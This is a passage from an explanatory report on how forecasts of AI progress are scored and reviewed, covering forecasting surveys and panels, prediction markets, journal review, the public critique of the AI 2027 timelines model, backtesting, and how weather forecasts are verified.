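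The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but no such evidence for the trend algorithm. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

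One purpose of the tournament was to find out whose long-range warnings deserve trust. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. Because the most accurate participants did not share a view of the risks by 2100, their accuracy did not lend support to any particular view.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Forecasters did much better on benchmarks in a later, shorter exercise. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 did. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

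| Measure | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
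| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The starting values make some of these forecasts look more impressive than they were. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, and the organisers added these figures to the survey several weeks after its release. People who answered late had much less progress left to predict, while some who answered early used 55% as their starting point for SWE-bench.

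The close match on RE-Bench was partly luck. The outcome of 1.13 is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher. Some respondents also forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the tasks' theoretical maximums, apparently without checking the maximum.

The forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, where their median forecast was 88%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because other analyses put the error rate at 5–10% and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. However, OpenAI's audit found that at least 16% of the problems have tests that reject correct solutions. If that is right, a system that solves every problem without having seen the answers would score at most about 84%, so the median forecast may have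 been out of reach.

Cybench was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was far too low. Some respondents didn't look at the trend and argued only that the tasks were hard. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because skill at cyberattacks would attract scrutiny.

The revenue forecast of $16 billion was too low by almost half. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' combined figure at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the later figure. Measured in doublings, the outdated figure therefore explains about half of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

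Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, and for the other three the median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. All three ratings rose. The mean Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge accuracy. On the CBRN question, many respondents doubted that AI could devise a truly new threat. They may have been right, but the rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to people with basic training, which is apparently why it rose.

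Almost everyone who took part already followed AI closely. The organisers recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About 73% of respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The survey shows that these well-informed enthusiasts did well in one year of fast progress, but they might well have overshot in a slow one. The survey also had no comparison group of sceptics or superforecasters.

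Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate on short-range questions than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was not significant. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also found that people's short-range accuracy gave little indication of their long-range views.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its panel, LEAP, to last longer than any of these exercises. It began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute chose prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel is a good guide to the advice governments receive, but its members are not necessarily good forecasters. For comparison, the institute surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members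 of the public.

The institute plans to survey the panel monthly until 2028 and had completed eight surveys by May 2026. It rewards accuracy and asks for written reasons as well as numbers. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Panelist Benjamin Todd later called his forecasts "formal (if rushed)".

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can distinguish changes of mind from changes in who took part, which a one-off tournament cannot do. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked panelists how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The institute reports that among those who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, to 7.89, and by 0.20 for experts, to 8.06, which narrowed the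 gap between the groups.

Few of the panel's forecasts have reached their deadlines, but a question about the best score to date can be partly settled early, because the best score cannot fall. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several forecasts with results up to October 2026. Together with the institute's own posts, this gives the following early results:

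| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | at least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |
| Share of US work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | about 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
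| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

The clearest miss is FrontierMath, where AI passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 about four years early. Epoch AI replaced the benchmark's faulty problems in June 2026, but this change to the test is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Results on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, need more caution. The survey closed on 20 December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached 33%, which was also the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. But a reader pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. With so few problems, that score has a standard error of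 about 12 percentage points. When the panel received the question, the leading models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight correct answers. The median forecast of 14% was too low on either figure.

The panelists expected the time horizon to grow from the survey's baseline of 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026. That is 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months, which was the average pace from 2019 to 2025. With a doubling every four months, the horizon would reach 6.4 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of six. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, and the faster one continued.

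The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster chose 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, so the experts' medians imply that growth would slow to little more than one doubling in three or four years. No trend in METR's data shows such a slowdown, so the panelists must have had some other reason to expect one.

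The forecast for AI-assisted work was 4%, below the outcome of 5.7%. Panelists who started from the outdated baseline of 2% were expecting the share to double, but it rose by only about 40% from the revised baseline of 4.1%. They overestimated its growth, so it would be a mistake to blame them for underestimating AI here.

### A solved problem that may still count as unsolved

The panel's question about the Millennium Prize Problems could resolve as "no" even after AI had solved one. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he read the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. It recognises a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general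 acceptance by mathematicians. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025. Mayland therefore put the chance at 2% for 2027, but at 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median expert and median superforecaster both gave about 20% for 2030.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd, who had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, now calls that "woefully off". But under the Clay rules the claim cannot count until at least September 2028, so the 2027 question should resolve No, which would give Todd's 7% an excellent Brier score of 0.005.

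Mayland deserves credit for reading the rules, but his 2% should not count as evidence that he foresaw the pace of AI mathematics. His 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, is more informative. He says the biggest influence on it was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was reliable or exaggerating.

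Mayland was much less optimistic about the adoption of driverless vehicles, which depends on roads and regulators as well as software. These vehicles made 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. He assumed that the share would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. If Mayland's forecast is closer, that will suggest the experts overestimated how fast a capability spreads, which is separate from how fast it improves.

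The ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, moved on to AI disasters, cybercrime and government restrictions on models. One question concerns a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. Panelists' answers to such questions may matter a great deal to policymakers, but the institute will struggle to score them because, if no such catastrophe happens, forecasts of 0.1% and 2% will get almost the same Brier score.

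### Platforms and markets

Metaculus has collected forecasts about AI for longer than the panel has existed, but its overall track record could look good even if its users forecast AI poorly. Suppose a platform has resolved 2,000 questions, 100 of them about AI. If its users have a Brier score of 0.25 on AI, no better than answering 50% every time, and 0.10 on other subjects, its overall score is 0.1075. Few readers would notice from that score that the AI forecasts were poor.

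Even a separate score for AI questions would mainly cover those that resolved quickly. Metaculus's best-known AI forecast, the date of AGI, has moved by almost four decades since 2020 and has never been scored. The platform's users have also changed since then, so new people joining may explain some of the movement.

Metaculus publishes results on how well AI systems themselves forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in that summer's contest, a difference far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been about 20 points. An AI had also won the Metaculus Cup in September, with other AI systems second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, on the blog Telling the Future, compares such tournament wins to exhibition results. Its author works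 with an AI forecasting company, so he has no obvious reason to play them down. Like benchmarks, these contests measure an AI capability, so their results don't show how well anyone predicts AI capabilities.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative is another open platform. It grew out of Foretell, a project at Georgetown University, and aims its questions at policymakers, so they are more likely to cover export controls or a rival country's chips as well as benchmark scores. Its AI questions would also need to be scored separately.

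Prediction markets give people a financial reason to correct a bad forecast, provided the deadline is near. For distant events the price becomes harder to interpret. If a contract pays $1 in T years, a buyer who believes the event has probability p and could earn interest at rate i elsewhere should pay at most

p / (1 + i)^T.

If a prediction market pays no interest on stakes, someone who gives AGI a 50% chance within seven years and can earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay no more than 38 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by then. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will think the trader gives AGI a 38% chance. Markets also need customers. In Astral Codex Ten's view, both prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, and disputes over resolution criteria are a further problem.

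A trader's profit is also a kind of track record, but a poor measure of skill. Hindustan Times reports that a developer of one AI forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. If every bet were fair, the chance of doing this would be at most 35 in 1.94 million, or about one in 55,000. However, this developer is known because of the result, so luck is a more plausible explanation than it would be for someone picked in advance. Among several hundred thousand people who tried the same thing, a few could succeed by luck alone. The total also doesn't show whether any of the bets were about AI.

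### Who forecasts AI well, and how far ahead

The best results so far come from people who follow AI closely and forecast benchmark scores about a year ahead. The AI Digest respondents were nearly right on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two more. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress over roughly three years. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped there, but a good record in geopolitical forecasting did not.

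This advantage may not last. In 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon two years earlier than the median expert did. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was also earlier, at 2047 compared with 2050. They have either learned from their mistakes or overcorrected, and it won't be clear which until the outcomes are known.

Todd ranks AI company leaders above both. Looking back over 18 months, he finds that the leaders were a little too optimistic about the pace of progress and nearly everyone else underestimated it. He suggests that what the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Two of his own formal forecasts were wrong, both because he expected much slower progress. The comparison is worth taking seriously, but he chose many of the statements himself after the outcomes were known. Most of the leaders' boldest claims, which put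 human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, are also still unresolved.

The ranking also depends on what counts as progress. Todd relies mainly on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Naam looks at how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI, and finds that the length of task it completes at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. So a forecaster could be too cautious about test scores but too bold about useful work. The AI Digest survey only partly fits this pattern. Its respondents predicted benchmarks better than wider effects. About a third as many Americans as they expected named technology as the country's most important problem. But they underestimated revenue by almost half, which suggests customers found the systems more useful than expected.

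Hardly any AI forecasts that look more than about three years ahead have been scored. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the participants answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

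## Journals and the review of forecasting methods

Academic journals review the methods behind some AI forecasts before publishing them. Reviewers can do this even for a forecast about 2040, which nobody can score yet. Many of the most influential forecasts, including Biological Anchors and *AI 2027*, came out as online reports rather than in journals.

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) has published two of the large surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts. In 2011, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, which covers forecasts about every kind of technology, published a survey by Seth Baum and colleagues in which 21 people at an AGI conference estimated when machines would reach human level. The *International Journal of Forecasting* mostly publishes forecasting methods and the results of contests between them. Machine learning conferences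 review papers much as journals do, and have accepted ForecastBench and METR's original paper on time horizons.

### What reviewers check

An editor typically sends a manuscript to two or three researchers, who review it without pay. For a survey, the reviewers look at who answered, how the questions were worded and whether the statistics support the conclusions. For a forecasting method, they usually expect a comparison with simple alternatives on data that the authors did not use for fitting. They rarely run the code themselves.

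Data and code policies vary. JAIR asks authors to complete a reproducibility checklist. The *International Journal of Forecasting* normally expects authors to supply their data or explain how to get it, though editors can make exceptions. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* encourages authors to share data. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, also has a checklist but does not require code for most papers.

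Readers can use open code to reproduce a forecast's graphs, but not the judgement behind its inputs. If a forecaster sets a parameter by intuition, the code contains only the number they chose, without their reasons for choosing it.

None of these journals routinely checks forecasts after their dates have passed. They may print corrections, but these normally concern whether a paper was sound when it appeared. Occasionally a researcher checks old forecasts on their own initiative. In 2002, Richard Albright reviewed 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. He reported in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* that fewer than half had come true in time.

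### Two years to print

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It posted a preprint in January 2024, but the reviewed version did not appear in JAIR until October 2025. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024, and the results were published 21 months later, in September 2026.

AI changed a great deal between each survey and the publication of its results. METR gives a time horizon of 3.6 minutes for a version of GPT-4 released in November 2023, just after the earlier survey. GPT-5, which was already on sale when the JAIR article appeared, had a horizon of 214 minutes, an increase of almost six doublings. In the month of the later survey, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. By the time that survey's results came out, the best score was 94%, on a corrected version of the test.

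If time horizons double every four months, they grow 38-fold during a 21-month delay. Even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, they grow eightfold.

A two-year delay can make even a long-range forecast out of date. The median forecast for human-level AI was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted about a year before. A reader in October 2025 who took 2047 as AI researchers' current view was relying on what those researchers thought when GPT-4 was the leading model.

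A slow review could at least give authors time to compare their early forecasts with events. In 2023, survey respondents gave at least an even chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. A reviewer in 2025 could have asked how close existing systems were, but journals do not normally require such a comparison.

### Reviewing the plan before the results

Reviewers do most of their work on a registered report before the results exist. Authors submit their question, data source and analysis plan. If reviewers approve the plan, the editor promises to publish the paper whatever the results are. Reviewers then read the finished paper, mainly to check that the authors followed the plan and drew reasonable conclusions. Several hundred journals offer this format, most often in psychology and related fields.

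Researchers would submit a forecasting model's equations, code and parameters, together with a baseline, a scoring rule and some early predictions, such as the longest 80% time horizon at the end of each of the next three years. Reviewers could ask for changes before anyone relied on the model. The researchers would then freeze the model, wait for the outcomes, and publish the scores even if they were bad. Unlike publishing an ordinary article, publishing the model would commit the journal to returning to the forecast.

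Researchers would probably want to update their model long before three years had passed. They could publish new versions as long as the frozen one was still scored. A bigger limitation is that three yearly results from the same trend provide little more evidence than one independent test.

Paid open evaluation is quicker to arrange because the work is already public. The Unjournal, a nonprofit that focuses mainly on economics and social science, pays researchers to evaluate such papers. It publishes their reports with numerical ratings, and the authors can reply. It does not publish the papers itself, so authors can still submit them to a journal.

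An organisation that publishes open evaluations could pay one evaluator to run a forecasting model's code and another to judge its assumptions, then ask both to review any new version the authors release. Journal reviewers seldom have time for that much work. But the organisation cannot stop a faulty model from being published, and its evaluation may attract far fewer readers than the forecast did.

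### titotal and the superexponential curve

The *AI 2027* timelines model got a detailed public review without a journal or a commissioned evaluator. The computational physicist titotal (2025), working in their spare time, reviewed the model's equations and roughly 300 lines of code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published on 19 June, eleven weeks after the model came out. By then, almost a million people had visited the scenario's website.

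The model estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions starts with METR's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes in early 2025, and extends it to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland put that horizon at ten years of human work and Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half.

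They gave most of the weight to two curves. One was an ordinary exponential with a doubling every 4.5 months. On the other, the "superexponential", each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the initial doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

t = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

With T = 4.5 and r = 0.9, this total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings there are. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in early 2029.

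titotal pointed out that this date does not depend on how capable AI is at the start. Suppose a year of work is 2,000 hours. From a horizon of 15 minutes, Lifland's ten years is 16.3 doublings away, which takes 37 months. From 15 nanoseconds it is 52 doublings away, which takes 45 months. So an AI system with a horizon 60 billion times shorter would need only eight more months to become a superhuman coder. (These figures leave out any effect of AI on the speed of research.)

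In December 2025, the AI 2027 team replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the initial doubling time, because on this theory doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but the date of the infinite horizon still depends entirely on two numbers, and the original model treated one of them, the 10%, as certain. At 5% the infinite horizon would come after 90 months, and at 15% after 30. Lifland added uncertainty about this number in an update posted in June 2025, shortly before the critique.

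The forecasters had also made a mistake in one of their arguments for the superexponential. They noted that companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished model, and took this as a sign that progress was speeding up. titotal showed that it means progress was slower than the release dates suggest, and the team accepted this. If a company releases two models two years apart, and finished the first seven months before its release but the second only a month before, it took 30 months to get from one to the other.

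The larger dispute over the superexponential is still open. The team argues that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential never reaches. It also argues that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so someone who can manage a thousand-year project needs little extra skill for a two-thousand-year one. It now thinks the original 45% for the superexponential was too low. titotal finds the arguments weak and wants evidence from data.

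Even if both arguments are right, they do not show that each doubling is 10% easier than the last, or that doublings start getting easier at horizons of minutes. When Lifland separately estimated how hard each doubling would be, he expected them to get substantially easier only at horizons of weeks to months. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons.

METR's measurements could not show by mid-2026 whether the exponential or the superexponential was more accurate. With the original central estimates, and again leaving out any effect of AI on research, the exponential gives an 80% horizon of 1 hour 51 minutes in May 2026, and the superexponential gives 2 hours 21 minutes. METR's figure that month was 3 hours 6 minutes, on a revised set of tasks. The two curves are only a third of a doubling apart, much less than METR's margin of error. By April 2027 they would be at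 about 10 hours and 38 hours, far enough apart to test against each other if METR can measure horizons that long.

### The bugs and the plotted curve

titotal also ran the model backwards, and this exposed a bug. The model multiplies the pace of AI research by a factor v, which grows from v₀ = 1.1 in early 2025 to v₁ = 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives (Lifland's estimates). If x is the share of the way covered so far, the code used

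v = v₀^(1−x) × v₁^x.

This gives 3.06 halfway to the superhuman coder. Half the distance in the other direction, at x = −0.5, it gives 0.4, as if early AI tools had cut the pace of research by more than half. That contradicted the forecasters' own view that the tools had sped it up slightly. Lifland had meant to apply the formula only to the gain over working without AI:

v = 1 + (v₀ − 1)^(1−x) × (v₁ − 1)^x.

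The intended formula gives 1.87 halfway and 1.01 in the past. Correcting the bug delayed the median date for the superhuman coder by nine months.

The team also fixed problems found by another reader, Peter Johnson, and made a few improvements of its own. Together, these changes moved the median date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The team calls revisions like this normal in such a young field, though this one nearly doubled the median wait after publication, from 28 months to 55.

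The model's other version, which the forecasters preferred, started with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. In their write-up, they fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to predict when AI would match the best human experts. titotal found that the simulation used Lifland's and Jurkovic's own estimates instead of the curve. The curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

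titotal had at first written that the write-up left these estimates out, and withdrew the claim when the team pointed out that they were there. The team defended the use of judgement to adjust the curve, but agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and dropped it from the next model. titotal had also objected that the forecasters simply guessed the highest score AI could reach. Here the forecasters had a good case. A fit without any such guess suggested that the scores were already near their maximum, at about 0.5, yet they had reached 1.13 by the end of 2025.

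The forecast's best-known graph could also mislead readers, who could easily assume that its steep curve through METR's measurements came from the model. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve was only a simplified illustration. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out METR's two earliest models.

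After the critique, the team found that it had plotted the curve wrongly as well. The code made each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. Doubling a logarithm squares the original number, so a horizon measured in seconds would go from 8 to 64 instead of from 8 to 16. As a result, the curve rose too quickly in 2025, although it was about right by early 2027.

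Members of the team had shared versions of this graph when new AI models landed near the curve, and described the match as weak evidence for the forecast. They now argue that plotting the wrong curve understated their case, because it was above the forecasting model's typical path in 2025. They may be right about the pace of progress, but comparing new data with a curve the forecasting model did not produce is a poor way to test that model.

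### How well public review worked

In its reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group credits titotal with four points: the bug in the speed-up formula, the need to look more closely at the model's paths (including how well they fit past data), the weak arguments for superexponential growth, and the poorly connected parts of the RE-Bench version. The group rejected most of the other criticisms. It added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", revised the graph and paid titotal $500. AI Futures Project published a replacement model on 31 December 2025.

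The review was much faster than a journal's and examined the code more deeply than most journal reviews do. But it depended on one volunteer's interest and skill. Another reader had already run the simulation and set the chance of superexponential growth to almost zero because it looked suspicious. That reader admitted in *The practical value of flawed models* to missing how strange the curve was and many of the other problems.

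There was also no editor to decide which objections mattered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the critique but argued in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that its standard for matching past data was sometimes too strict, and that the word "bad" in the critique's title was unnecessary.

The reply has a small error of its own. A footnote gives a doubling time of about four months for the 80% horizon between the model's publication on 1 April 2025 and the release of GPT-5 on 7 August. That figure is based on a gap of 3.2 months, but the actual gap is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. The error does not affect the forecast, but an editor or reviewer might have caught it.

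### A rival curve

titotal had also shown that very different curves fit METR's data about equally well. Two curves with three parameters each were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 one gave a time horizon of a few months and the other gave infinity. The AI 2027 team agreed with this point.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off, to METR's figures for 15 leading models. METR had reported that the turning point of such a curve, where growth begins to slow, would be far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

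The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because the two curves were fitted to different quantities. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, while they fitted the sigmoid to the horizon itself, which gives the latest models far more influence. If the horizon is in minutes, a curve that assigns three minutes to a model with a two-second horizon is wrong by a factor of 90 but adds only about 9 to the total squared error.

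They also acknowledge that they evaluated their curves only on the data used to fit them, because there were too few models to hold any back. They say METR's analysis has the same limitation. A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so they present theirs as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and do not claim to have refuted it.

New data soon counted against the simple sigmoid. The ceiling of a sigmoid is twice its height at the inflection point. If that point came before GPT-5's release in August 2025, no later model could have much more than twice GPT-5's time horizon. But Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had 3.4 times GPT-5's horizon on METR's updated tasks. That ratio falls to about two if METR's public tasks are left out, so the evidence against the sigmoid is not quite as clear as it looks. The old exponential trend was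 also too low. A doubling every seven months from GPT-5 gives about six and a half hours for February 2026, while METR measured almost twelve.

Ge and colleagues also built a model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for "reasoning", the gains from training models to work through problems step by step. It stays close to METR's trend until July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. It is harder to test because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure the newest models' horizons.

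### Backtesting

Forecasters do not have to wait for new data to find out how a method performs on data it has not seen. In a backtest, they choose a date in the past, fit the model using only what was known then, and compare its forecast with what happened next. They then move the date forward and repeat the process. Here are two rounds for a simple method that takes METR's latest 80% time horizon and assumes a fixed doubling time:

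| Period | Horizon at the start | Forecast with a 7-month doubling | Forecast with a 4.5-month doubling | METR's figure at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to August 2025 | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 35 minutes | 26 minutes |
| August 2025 to May 2026 | 26 minutes | 63 minutes | 104 minutes | 186 minutes |

The seven-month doubling time fits the earlier period almost exactly but is much too slow for the later one. Part of the later rise came from METR's new tasks, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If the 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, the comparable result is about 120 minutes, which is still closer to the faster forecast. An analyst who stopped after one round would have chosen the wrong doubling time for the next nine months.

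A backtest also needs the data as they stood at the time, before later corrections. The analyst usually knows what happened, which can influence the choice of model. For example, someone who builds a model in 2026 with a separate term for reasoning and tests it from 2023 is using an idea that few forecasters would have thought to include in 2023.

Running a finished model backwards, as titotal did, is a weaker check because the model's parameters already reflect recent data, but it can still catch absurd results. The AI 2027 team did not try this before publication and says that doing so would have revealed the bug in the speed-up formula.

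Saks (2026), in *The Validation Crisis*, argues that AI forecasters should adopt backtesting and other checks from quantitative finance, where traders who try hundreds of strategies can easily mistake luck for skill. Kacper Saks, an engineer who builds trading systems, self-published the book without peer review. He proposes widening a forecast's interval to allow for the number of model versions its author may have tried before choosing one. Forecasters rarely disclose that number, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

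Saks preregistered a prediction that his method would make the interval around a 2024 forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner at least 2.3 times as wide. It became only 1.285 times as wide, so a ten-year interval would grow to about 13 years instead of the 23 or more he expected. Saks reports the failure prominently and blames his intuition, not the method. But the method may instead miss much of the overconfidence he expected it to find, and one failed prediction cannot show which explanation is right.

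### RAND's proposal for permanent review

Sarma and colleagues want institutions to take over work that now depends on people like titotal and Saks. They recommend transparent sensitivity analyses, regular comparisons between predictions and outcomes, and red teams to challenge the main assumptions of influential models. They also want funders to support a wider range of forecasting methods.

Together with the replication that they found missing, this would have meant four kinds of work for the *AI 2027* model:

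- Replication: another team rebuilds the model from its written description and compares the results. The description contained almost no equations, and Lifland says it was not precise enough to show which speed-up formula he had intended. A replication team would have had to ask him, and might have found the bug before publication.
- Competing models: analysts fit the exponential, the superexponential, the sigmoid and other curves to the same data, freeze them all, and score them on the next year's measurements.
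- Sensitivity analysis: reviewers change the inputs, separately and together, to see which ones drive the result. This gets difficult in large models. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI could automate intellectual work has about 70 parameters, which makes 2,415 pairs and 54,740 groups of three. Saks notes that the published analysis mostly varied them one at a time.
- Red teaming: people with no stake in the forecast look for the strongest reasons it could be wrong, including errors in the code and misleading graphs.

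Sarma and colleagues say the reviewers should be independent of the organisations whose future they forecast. They suggest spreading the work across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, so that it would survive if one institution lost interest or funding. The possible funders they name include the US National Science Foundation and two government research agencies, DARPA and IARPA.

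A permanent team would also need to work quickly. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual reviews.

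## How weather, earthquake, protein and epidemic forecasts are tested

Meteorologists, seismologists, structural biologists and epidemiologists have long-running institutions that test forecasts under fixed rules. Most of these institutions use prospective tests, in which forecasters commit to a prediction, such as where a hurricane will be on Thursday, before the outcome exists. Protein researchers use blind tests, in which the outcome may already exist but the forecasters can't see it. A laboratory determines a protein's shape and keeps it secret while others try to predict it.

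Under either design, forecasters cannot adjust their methods to fit the answer. A blind test gives results sooner because nobody has to wait for an event, but it fails if the answer leaks.

### Weather and hurricanes

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, sets the rules for testing global weather forecasts. The centres that run large computer models of the atmosphere calculate a standard set of scores for their own forecasts and exchange them through a lead centre. WMO gave that role to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in 2011, according to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)*. According to WMO's *Forecast Verifications*, the testing is meant to help users make the best use of the forecasts and help the centres see what to improve.

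The rules cover details that could otherwise change a centre's score. Under a revision that WMO approved in 2011, centres compare forecasts with outcomes on a grid of 1.5 degrees instead of 2.5, and they all use the same long-term averages to define normal weather. ECMWF publishes its competitors' forecast scores alongside its own, but fixed procedures leave it little room to favour itself. Each centre's use of its own model-based reconstruction of the weather to check its forecasts is a bigger weakness, because a fault that affects both can hide part of the error. Centres must also compare their forecasts with weather balloon readings, which avoids this problem.

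The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes a detailed test of its own forecasts every year. For each storm in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific, NHC issues a forecast every six hours. It predicts the storm's position and maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. If NHC issues a special advisory before the next forecast is due, it still scores the original forecast.

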